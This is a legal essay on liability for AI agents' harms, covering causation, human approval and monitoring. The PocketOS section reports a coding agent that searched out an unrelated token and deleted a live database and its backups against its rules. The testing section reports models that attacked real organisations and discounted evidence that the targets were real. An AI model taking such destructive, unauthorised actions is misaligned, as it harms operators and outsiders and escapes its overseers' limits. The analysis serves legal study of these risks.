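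*Quoine* is a contract case, and the defence of mistake depended on whether B2C2 knew of the mistake and exploited it. Negligence requires much less, since an administrator can be careless without trying to exploit anyone. The software was also deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge said that such programs "have no mind of their own" (quoted in SCL's *Explainable machine learning*). An AI agent can respond to the same email in different ways, so what its designer knew is less useful for explaining why it acted as it did.

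Many settings are deterministic, though, even when the agent is not, so the court's method suits an agent's settings better than its behaviour. For example, a limit of €10,000 always blocks a payment of €10,001 and allows any number of payments of €9,600. The majority's longer period is also useful, because under it an administrator who learns in March that the agent accepts new bank details by email, and changes nothing, can't defend a loss in June by arguing that nobody knew this in January.

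### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the system when a credential didn't work.
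2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It looked for a token, a kind of digital key, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
4. The token also allowed its holder to delete live data, and Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

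The deletion took nine seconds and erased the backups along with the data. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered the data.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against unrequested destructive commands. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The list is better evidence of how little the written rules achieved, and Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

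PocketOS, the operator, left a live token where the agent could read it and had no recent restorable backup outside Railway. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. That is a little harsh if Crane's account is right, because nobody decided to give it that access. He didn't know the token could delete anything, and says he would never have stored it if he had.

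In negligence, the question would be whether he should have known. Crane complains that Railway's tokens all carry full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but admits that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Even a narrower token might not have saved the data. Except for a login system for outside apps, the options Abdelwahab lists limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there. A token for managing a live service's domains would presumably still have given the agent access to that service. PocketOS is more open to criticism for keeping the token where the agent could get it.

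Railway's own choices are easier to link to the harm. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent directly to its systems took effect at once. The same delay for direct commands would have left time to reverse the deletion, regardless of what the agent did or who left the token accessible. Railway has since added that delay.

The case against Cursor's maker depends on what it promised. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation described guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy live systems. If so, PocketOS could argue that it relied on a protection that didn't work. Cursor's maker might answer that "can stop" is not a guarantee.

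PocketOS would struggle to argue that the agent's unexpected search for a token broke the chain of causation. In *Topp*, the bus company that left a key in the ignition escaped liability because a thief chose to take the minibus. Here, PocketOS's own agent, not a thief, picked up the token while doing the company's work. A rental firm that lost bookings would therefore have good reason to claim against PocketOS first, most likely under its contract, and leave PocketOS to pursue Railway and Cursor's maker.

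### Tests with an open internet connection

Anthropic both developed its Claude models and arranged for them to run in tests of their hacking ability. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes how the models broke into the systems of three real organisations during these tests. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional network and was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

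In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026.

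In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In the September assessment, however, it said that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

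If one of the victims sued and Anthropic blamed the models' recklessness, the argument would probably fail. Anthropic had told the models to attack something, had switched off the safeguards that its public products carry, and was relying on isolation to keep the attacks inside the test. Isolation is meant to prevent exactly this kind of attack on an outsider. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the models also stuck to their assigned task. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, which comes close to conceding "but for" causation.

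Blaming Irregular would not be a much better defence for Anthropic. Anthropic accepted that both companies could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, for example by testing every route to the internet first. When two companies each fail to check the same connection, neither failure looks extreme enough to relieve the other company of responsibility. The rule on purely financial loss would be a bigger obstacle for the victims, because they had no contract with either company.

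In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It asked outside testers to block internet access by default, verify the block before every test, keep access keys outside the environment and state which targets are in scope. It also asked them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the first wording still makes sense, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

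American courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare. One company's rules are not yet an industry practice, but a tester who ignored them now would need to explain why.

In a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access. An operator that chooses a setting deliberately can't claim it didn't know about it, but may find the setting easier to defend than an accidental one if it can show that it weighed the danger and had a good reason to accept it.

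### When a criminal misuses or tricks the agent

The Taskforce compared the developer of an AI system to a knife manufacturer, which presumably knows that some customers may stab people but is not generally liable when one does. Freshfields explain that the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. In a passage that Pinsent Masons quote, the Taskforce concluded that someone who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of it unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the person could and should have stopped the misuse but did not. For general-purpose AI, the Taskforce would expect more exceptional facts before anyone but the bad actor is held liable.

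A&O Shearman doubt that the comparison is as strong as the Taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage than misuse of a knife. They still expect liability to be very rare for developers of general-purpose models, partly because English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to an unlimited class of people, and partly because most established developers have extensive safeguards.

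The comparison has another weakness in the invoice case. Unlike an attacker wielding a knife, the fraudster only sent an email, and the firm's own agent made the payments while doing the firm's work. It is unclear whether this counts as "misuse" by a bad actor or as an autonomous act by the agent. The Taskforce thinks developers and operators are highly likely to be liable for autonomous acts if acts of that kind were foreseeable. The two rules start from opposite presumptions, so the label could matter a good deal.

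If the misuse rule applies, the first exception probably doesn't help a client who sues the firm or the developer. An agent that pays invoices isn't obviously dangerous just because a forged email can fool it, since one can fool a clerk too. The client's case would be stronger if the developer knew that the agent would accept new bank details from anyone and sold it without a safeguard. The developer also couldn't rely on the point about general-purpose AI, because a payment agent has one purpose and fraud is a well-known risk of it.

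The second exception fits the firm's case much better. The administrator could have given the agent a list of approved account numbers that no email could change. A list of approved supplier names would not have stopped the fraud, because the fraudster posed as a real supplier with a new account. Businesses know about this kind of fraud, and the precaution is cheap, so the administrator should probably have taken it. If so, the fraudster's crime would not relieve the firm of liability to a client whose money it lost.

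The developer may have had the same power if it could update the agent after selling it. The Taskforce thought that developers who have already sent out updates to deal with risks are more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman acknowledge that this seems to punish responsible developers, but argue that a developer who withholds a safety update runs a bigger risk of being sued.

### Is it only hindsight?

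After almost any loss, someone can find a setting that would have prevented it. An agent has hundreds of possible settings, and the one that mattered looks obvious only in hindsight. If the existence of such a setting were enough for liability, operators would in effect be strictly liable for everything their agents do.

The objection is serious, and the judges in *Quoine* considered a similar one. They said that programmers "are not expected to be prophets" and asked whether Mr Boonen had contemplated the type of mistake that occurred, not its details. American federal courts guard against hindsight through Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A claimant can't use a later improvement to prove earlier negligence, but may use it to show that a precaution was possible if the defendant denies that. So Railway's new 48-hour delay and Anthropic's new rules for testers would not by themselves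 prove that either company had been careless.

A court can avoid hindsight by asking whether the agent's task required the access it had, because it can answer that without knowing anything about the accident. At PocketOS, a routine job in a test system did not require a key to live data. The models in Anthropic's tests did not need the internet, and both companies had intended the tests to run without it. The companies did not have to predict a malicious software package to see why the connection should be closed.

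But unnecessary access isn't always careless. Checking a connection before a dangerous test is a small job, while finding every forgotten token on a programmer's computer can be a big one, and Crane had no particular reason to suspect this token. For events in April 2026, the hindsight objection is therefore stronger for PocketOS than for Anthropic. It is weaker for a company that leaves such a token within an agent's reach today, after a widely publicised warning.

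The invoice agent needed access to the bank account, so giving it the credentials was reasonable. The administrator's failure to restrict who could receive the money is harder to defend. If the administrator had considered a list of approved accounts and rejected it because the firm pays dozens of new suppliers every week, a note recording that reasoning at the time would be a respectable defence. A court might still ask why the agent could not have paid familiar accounts by itself and held payments to new ones for someone to check.

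## When is a human approval a real decision?

A person's approval of an AI agent's action is a real decision when the person has adequate information, enough time, the competence to judge the action, the authority to refuse it, and a way to check the facts other than the agent's account. No court has adopted this list. It combines older cases on whether a later check ends liability for an earlier fault with data protection rules on whether a person or a machine made a decision. A real decision can still be mistaken, and a mistaken approval usually leaves the people who acted earlier liable. They escape liability most easily when the approver knew what was wrong and went ahead anyway.

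### Goods that somebody could have examined

Manufacturers have long argued that someone who handled the product later should have caught their mistakes. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), May Donoghue said she had drunk ginger beer in a Paisley café before the remains of a snail came out of the bottle. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue under. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care if her story was true.

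In Donoghue v Stevenson, Lord Atkin said that a manufacturer owes a duty of care for products that reach the consumer with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". The ginger beer bottle was opaque and sealed, so the café owner could not have seen a snail in it. The manufacturer would have had a better argument against liability if the glass had been clear.

In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1935), Dr Grant developed severe dermatitis from woollen underwear in which the manufacturer had left too much of a chemical. The company pointed out that he could have removed the danger by washing the underwear before wearing it. The Privy Council still held the company liable, because nobody expected customers to do that. So a manufacturer that wants to rely on a later check needs a good reason to expect one.

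The manufacturer won in *Evans v Triplex Safety Glass* (1936). Mr Evans bought a Vauxhall with a toughened-glass windscreen made by Triplex. About a year later, the windscreen shattered while he was driving and injured him and members of his family. The judge rejected his claim against Triplex, partly because Vauxhall could have examined the glass before fitting it. But the judge also thought that the fitting might have strained the glass, and that something other than a defect might have broken it. Those doubts would probably have defeated the claim by themselves, so *Evans* is weak support for the idea that an unused chance to check relieves the manufacturer of liability.

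*Taylor v Rover* (1966) is much stronger. A splinter flew off a badly hardened chisel at a Rover factory and injured a workman's eye. The same chisel had splintered and hurt someone a few weeks earlier, so Rover knew it was dangerous but left it in use. The judge held that keeping it in use with that knowledge broke the chain of causation between the manufacturer's mistake and the injury, so Rover was liable and the manufacturer was not.

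These cases apply well to an approval screen. Suppose the developer's screen shows the clerk a supplier's name and an amount, but not that the bank account is new. Like the café owner with the opaque bottle, the clerk can't see the problem. If the screen clearly shows that the account is new, the developer can argue that it had good reason to expect the clerk to check it. If the clerk knows that the account belongs to a fraudster and approves the payment anyway, the case resembles *Taylor*.

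### Doctors who stand between the drug and the patient

Under what American courts call the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The company may rely on the doctor to protect the patient because the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the drug's dangers against its benefits, and can decide not to prescribe it.

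The name "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). Chloroquine damaged a patient's sight, and the drug company had not properly warned doctors that this could happen to some users. The company lost despite the doctor's involvement, because a doctor without the necessary information can't protect patients.

In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a trained person was involved but nobody made an individual judgment about the patient. A nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave an eight-month-old girl a polio vaccine, and the girl developed polio. No doctor had considered whether she should have it. The appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure a warning reached her parents, because it had reason to know that clinics gave out the vaccine without a doctor's individual judgment.

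If the doctor already knew of the danger and would have prescribed the drug anyway, the patient's claim against the company usually fails, because a better warning would have made no difference.

The rule mainly concerns the duty to warn, and courts designed it for a profession with long training and its own duties to patients. Few people who approve an agent's work are in that position. A finance director considering one unusual payment is somewhat like the prescribing doctor, but a clerk working through a queue is more like the nurse at the clinic, who had no reason to pause over any particular child.

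### An honest manager and a biased recommendation

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician in Illinois and an army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented the time he spent on military duty and asked a colleague to help "get rid of him". She gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist. Her supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, later told the head of human resources, Linda Buck, that Staub had ignored the warning by leaving his desk without telling anyone. Staub said he had left a voicemail.

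Buck reviewed Staub's file and dismissed him. Nobody suggested that she had anything against reservists. Staub complained that Mulally had made up the accusation behind the warning. Buck did not ask Mulally about it, but spoke to another personnel officer and kept to her decision.

A jury awarded Staub $57,640 under a federal statute that protects reservists from discrimination. An appeals court reversed the verdict because Buck had looked into the facts herself and had not relied wholly on the two supervisors. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) that the hospital could still be liable. An earlier act can still be a proximate cause of harm even if someone later exercises their own judgment. Buck's decision was also a proximate cause, but injuries often have more than one. Her decision did not supersede the supervisors' acts, because a superseding cause must be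 "of independent origin" and unforeseeable.

The hospital argued that an independent investigation, at least, should protect an employer. The Court refused to adopt "such a hard-and-fast rule". An employer is not liable if it proves that the investigation led to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased act. But the biased report may still be a cause if the investigator considers it without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it. The Court added that an investigator who relies on facts from the biased supervisor has in effect delegated the fact-finding to that supervisor.

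Justice Alito agreed that Staub should win but thought this went too far. He pointed out that a judge who believes a witness does not hand over part of the decision to that witness. He would have protected an employer from liability if its manager, once alerted to possible bias, investigated reasonably and found too little evidence to dispute the report. But he agreed that a manager who rubber-stamps a recommendation has left the decision to whoever made the recommendation.

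For AI agents, the majority's point about fact-finding is more useful. A witness in court faces questions from the other side, whereas an agent that proposes a payment typically also selects the facts the approver sees. It may describe a forged invoice as matching the supplier's records. An approver who reads only that description has at most checked the agent's reasoning, not whether the invoice is genuine.

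Applying *Staub* to agents raises two difficulties. The case concerned intentional discrimination, and the Court required the supervisors to have intended the dismissal, whereas nobody at the developer intends a fraudster to be paid. Also, the supervisors and Buck all worked for the hospital, so the Court did not have to decide whether her decision relieved another company of liability. The case is therefore most useful to a client suing the invoice firm, which can't escape liability just by putting an honest clerk at the end of a bad process. It helps the firm less directly in a claim against the developer, although the Court took its account of proximate cause from general tort law, which would apply there too.

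### When European law treats a decision as automated

Data protection regulators have more experience than tort judges with approvals that exist mainly on paper. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the examples of a loan refused by a scoring model and a driver deactivated by fraud-detection software. A company can avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, so it has a reason to exaggerate that person's role.

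*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains that under official EU guidelines a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Reviewers must also consider all the relevant data. According to a 2019 blog post by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, they also need the "authority and competence" to go against the system's recommendation.

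The Dutch authority also considers what a human reviewer can add. If an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, a reviewer might quickly notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment. But a reviewer who has doubts about a job applicant may lose confidence in them after seeing that the algorithm scored the applicant 9, because a number looks more solid than an impression from an interview, even when the impression is better evidence. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

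The EU's highest court took a broad view of what counts as an automated decision in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank usually could not.

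So a person at the end of a process doesn't necessarily turn an automated decision into a human one. But the phrase "draws strongly" is vague, since a doctor draws strongly on a blood test and still makes the diagnosis. The lenders in *SCHUFA* almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, which suggests that a better test is how often the person reaches a different result, and why.

### Uber's reviewers

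In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined an approval step at Uber, which had shut four drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud and two members of its risk team made the decision. Uber's internal rules required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output.

The court held that three of the four decisions were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its reviewers had influenced them, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. For the fourth decision, Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really taken part. A rule requiring reviewers to think was not enough, but evidence that someone had done so in the particular case helped Uber.

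That October, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying with the April decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The Court of Appeal ruled on a case involving the ride-hailing company Ola on the same day. Drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how Ola allocated journeys (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The court treated these as automated decisions too, although none of them ended a driver's work outright. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the drivers in the Uber and Ola cases largely won access to the information they wanted.

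In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling them enough about it. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber maintains its policies include human review.

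### The British version

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach, but its rules still depend on what counts as human involvement. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban. Most organisations may now automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data.

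The Act has a different test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Under that test, a decision would not be entirely automated if a clerk could have clicked "no", even if the clerk read nothing. For everyone else, Parliament required the human involvement to be meaningful, so an unused opportunity should not be enough.

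The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, explains what meaningful involvement requires:

- The person reviews the decision while it can still be changed, and before it affects anyone.
- The person can influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to alter it.
- The person has enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks.
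- The person takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens before anyone knows whom a decision will affect. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person was involved. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will also inform a statutory code.

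The ICO has found many approvals that were not real decisions. Employers told it that their recruitment software only supported decisions, because a manager chose who went through to the next stage. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to assess everyone, but reviews green candidates carefully and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated even though the manager clicked the button, so a manager can make real decisions about only some of the candidates in a recruitment round.

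In October 2026 the ICO also began collecting evidence on AI agents. Its director of technology regulation said that agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted by Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

### A different question from who caused the loss

All these data protection rules determine whether a decision was automated, not who caused a loss. If a recruitment manager's approval is not a real decision, the employer has to provide the safeguards for automated decisions, and in the EU it may have broken the law by automating the decision at all. Those consequences do not establish whether the employer or the software's developer should pay a rejected candidate.

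The rules also don't cover most of what business agents do, because Article 22 protects people. Paying an invoice from a company, for example, is not a decision about a person.

A company may want opposite answers in the two settings. An employer facing the data protection regulator would want to show that its manager really decided. If it later sued the developer over a faulty score, it would want to show that the manager had no realistic chance of spotting the fault. A judge who saw both arguments could reasonably be sceptical.

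The data protection material is still useful in a negligence case because regulators have had to look closely at what people do when they approve a machine's proposals. Tort judges must establish the same facts before deciding whether an approval was informed and free, though they would use those facts for a different purpose than regulators do.

### Five conditions for a real decision

Put together, the two bodies of law suggest that an approver needs five things:

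- Adequate information. The approver must be able to see the facts that would reveal the problem. The café owner in *Donoghue* could not, and neither could the doctors in *Sterling Drug*.
- Time. The support for this comes mainly from data protection. The Dutch authority warns that time pressure can affect the outcome of a review, according to Privacy-Web, and the ICO found employers unable to show how managers with many applications avoided leaning too heavily on scores.
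- Competence. The learned intermediary rule assumes a doctor who can judge the risk, and the ICO expects training in the system's limits.
- Authority to refuse. Rover could have taken the chisel out of use. An approver who may only confirm payments, or who expects a reprimand for delaying them, has much less power than that.
- Independent judgment. The approver needs a source for the important facts other than the agent. This follows from *Staub*, where the file that Buck reviewed contained the biased supervisor's own warning.

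Independence is the most demanding of these and the easiest to overstate. Nobody can verify everything, and Justice Alito was right that relying on someone else's facts is a normal part of making decisions. A sensible version would require an independent source only for the facts that are most likely to be wrong and would do the most harm if they were. For a payment, the approver would need an independent source for the bank account but could usually rely on the agent for the invoice number.

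How much each condition matters depends on the case. A clerk needs no training in accounts to be alarmed by a €96,000 payment for a box of printer paper. The need for authority to refuse varies less, because a clerk who could not have refused a payment has not made a decision by approving it, however much they know.

A person may have everything on the list and use none of it. Data protection law and negligence law treat this differently. The ICO regards the decisions on the unread red applications as automated, even though the manager could have read them. In negligence, the earlier wrongdoer usually stays liable whether or not the approver had a proper chance to check. But an approver who had the time and information and didn't look is much easier to blame.

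### The clerk's batch approval

Suppose the five payments to the fraudster were in a batch of 60. The screen listed each supplier's name, invoice number and amount, and beside each payment the agent had written "details verified". The bank was due to process the batch at noon, and the clerk approved it at 11:50, four seconds after opening it.

The clerk did not know the most important fact, that the supplier's account had changed after an email. A careful reader might have found it odd that one supplier was getting five payments of €9,600, each just under the €10,000 limit. But the payments were scattered through a list of 60, and nothing on the screen gave the clerk a reason to compare them.

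Ten minutes was enough time to read the list but not to call suppliers. The clerk used only four seconds, so the firm can't blame the whole failure on the deadline. But a firm may create a habit of quick approval if it gives clerks a new batch every hour and praises speed.

The clerk was probably competent to match invoices with orders, but whether the clerk could also recognise payment fraud would depend on training. To assess the clerk's authority, a court would want to know whether the clerk could hold back one payment without rejecting the other 59. If the screen had only an "approve all" button and a "cancel all" button, the clerk had the power to refuse, but using it would have left dozens of honest suppliers unpaid.

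The approval fails most clearly on independence. The words "details verified" came from the agent, which had treated the forged email as genuine. To check the details, the clerk would have had to call the supplier on a number from the firm's own records, because the number in the email would have reached the fraudster.

This approval was therefore not a real decision about whether to pay the fraudster, and the developer should not be able to rely on it to break the chain of causation. The approval doesn't clear the firm either, because a client whose money went missing could argue that the firm set up a check that was very unlikely to work.

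A better process would change the analysis, but it might not end the developer's responsibility. Suppose the screen showed the new account at the top in red, and the clerk had the whole afternoon, training in fraud, a button for holding single payments and the supplier's real telephone number. The clerk decides that a call isn't worth the trouble and approves the payment. This is a real decision, though a careless one, and under the reasoning in *Staub* it joins the developer's mistake as a cause of the loss without replacing it.

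Now suppose the clerk calls, learns that the supplier has not changed its bank, and approves the payments anyway to clear the queue. The firm's own employee then went ahead despite knowing of the defect, as Rover did with the chisel. The developer would most likely escape liability.

If a firm gives its clerk too little time and information to make a real decision, the clerk's approval leaves the firm's claim against the developer intact. The firm might therefore seem to benefit from its own bad management. *Grant* partly addresses this problem by making the developer's reasonable expectations relevant. If the firm had promised in its contract to confirm every new bank account by telephone, the developer had good reason to expect a real check and could argue that the firm's failure to make one was the main cause of the loss. A court could also reduce the firm's damages for contributory negligence.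 But if the developer designed the screen that hid the new account, it would have little ground to complain that the clerk missed it.

### When checking makes things worse for the checker

In defamation, a person may be safer not reviewing an AI's output before it is published. Under English law, the publisher of a defamatory statement can be liable, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement counts anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication as a publisher. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce thinks a party is more likely to be a publisher if it manually reviews the AI's output before publication, or if it deliberately uses the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

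The suggestion makes sense as a description of publishing, since someone who reads a statement and releases it has taken part in releasing it. But it creates a perverse incentive to skip the review. In negligence, a careful check is usually a good defence. Liability for defamation does not generally depend on carelessness, so a reviewer who reads the text attentively and reasonably misses a false accusation may be worse off than someone who never opened it.

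The statutory defences may not help. One, in the Defamation Act 1996, protects people who were not the author, editor or publisher of a statement, took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a problem. A person who approves an agent's text before it goes out looks much like an editor. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the Taskforce considers it unclear how this defence, and another for website operators, would apply to AI-generated content.

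American online services faced the same problem in the 1990s. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material it carried without reviewing. Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York judge treated Prodigy as a publisher of its users' messages, largely because it screened them for offensive content. A service could apparently avoid liability by not screening. Congress changed that in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally stops courts from treating online services as the publishers of what their users write.

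For many businesses, the incentive to skip human review under English law is weaker than it looks. A company that uses an agent to write articles for its own website is likely to be a publisher whether or not it reviews them, because it deployed the agent for that purpose. Dropping the review would gain it little and would let more false statements through. The incentive is stronger for companies further from publication, such as one that supplies a model to others. But even a developer that only licenses a general-purpose model may be a publisher if it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note. Skipping review is therefore not a reliable way to avoid being a publisher.

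*Taylor* creates a milder version of the same problem. If Rover had not known about the first splinter, the chisel's manufacturer would have had a much weaker defence. It would still be a mistake for a firm to keep its clerks from learning too much about the agent's payments, because negligence covers what a reasonable firm would have found out as well as what it knew. Rover could have avoided liability for the second injury by throwing the chisel away once it knew about the first splinter.

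Keeping no log can hurt a firm in court, even though a record of a four-second approval would help a client who sues. Uber lost to three of the four drivers in its case partly because it could not show what its reviewers had done.

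## When does watching an agent, or failing to watch it, count?

Failing to watch an AI agent makes someone legally responsible for a harm only if they had a duty to watch and would probably have prevented the harm by watching carefully. The second condition is often harder to meet, because an agent can work much faster than anyone can read. In the invoice case, the manager was supposed to be watching the log while the agent sent five payments to the fraudster.

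### Why a failure to act needs a duty

Under the common law, people are generally liable for harm they cause, but not for harm they fail to prevent. In England and most of the United States, a stranger who sees a child drowning in a paddling pool can walk past without being liable to the family, however easy the rescue would have been. Without that limit, every employee who could open an agent's log might be liable whenever the agent made a mistake.

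A claimant therefore has to show why this particular person should have been watching. A monitor's duty usually has one of four sources:

- Creating the risk. Someone who sets a dangerous process going has to take care to keep it under control.
- Taking on the task. Someone who agrees to look after a person or a process has to do it with reasonable care.
- Statute. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though an agent that only pays invoices is probably not one.
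- Employment. Watching can be part of someone's job, in which case they owe the duty to their employer.

*Barrett v Ministry of Defence* (1995) shows how taking on a task creates a duty. A naval airman at a remote base in Norway drank until he passed out. His colleagues put him in his bunk, but nobody watched him properly, and he choked on his vomit. The Court of Appeal held that the navy had no duty to stop him from drinking. But once his colleagues had taken charge of him, the navy had to take reasonable care of him, and it had failed to do so.

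Turning up to help does not always create a duty. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police officers dealt with a crash on an icy road, put up a warning sign and took it away when they left. Another car then skidded on the ice, and Mr Tindall died in the collision. The UK Supreme Court rejected his widow's claim because the police had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. The judges accepted that the police could owe a duty if they knew, or should have known, that they were stopping someone else from protecting drivers.

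A manager who tells the accounts team to stop checking payments because "I'll watch the log" has removed a protection and must replace it, but a colleague from another department who opens the log out of curiosity takes on no duty.

The rule on omissions does little to protect the firm itself, because keeping an agent running is an act, much like keeping the diesel tank in *Empress*.

### Would a careful monitor have caught the error?

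Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 400 actions an hour and a careful monitor needs 30 seconds to read the log entry for each one. The monitor can then read 120 entries an hour, or 30% of the total. If they recognise every error they read, they catch 30% of the errors.

Suppose the monitor was out at lunch when the agent made a mistake that caused a loss. Being away was careless, but the claimant must also show that careful watching would more likely than not have prevented the loss. The claimant fails if the monitor could have read only 30% of the entries. If the agent had taken only 150 actions an hour, the same monitor could have read 80% of the entries, and the claimant would succeed.

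Courts usually award damages for the whole loss or for none of it. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy fell from a tree, and a hospital carelessly missed his hip injury for five days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding a permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the damages for the disability, but the House of Lords awarded him nothing for it. Someone who fails to monitor an agent is therefore liable for none of the loss if monitoring had a 30% chance of catching the error, and for all of it if the chance was 80%.

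Florida law has a similar threshold. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) that a judge must rule for the defendant if "the probabilities are at best evenly balanced". The same year, a federal appeals court rejected a father's claim over a fire retardant missing from a Tesla's batteries. Konnath (2025) reported in *11th Circ. Declines To Disturb Tesla Crash Suit Dismissal* that there was no evidence his teenage child would have survived the crash if the batteries had contained the retardant.

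No court will have figures as exact as 30% and 80%, but a judge could look at how many earlier errors the monitor had caught, or at experiments in which people oversee AI agents. Evidence about the particular error matters more than an average. If a red warning about the payment stayed on the screen for an hour, it hardly matters that the monitor could read only 30% of the ordinary entries.

### The case against whoever designed the job

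The monitor who could read only 30% of the entries has a good defence, because one person was assigned to watch an agent taking 400 actions an hour. The less that person could have achieved by watching carefully, the weaker the case against them and the stronger the case against whoever designed the job.

Suppose a careful designer would have slowed the agent to 150 actions an hour, and a careful monitor would miss 70 of every 100 errors at the faster speed but only 20 at the slower one. If the monitor would still catch every error they caught at the faster speed, the slower speed would have saved the claimant in about 50 of the 70 missed cases, or 71%. That is enough to make the designer's choice of speed a factual cause, even if the monitor was watching carefully.

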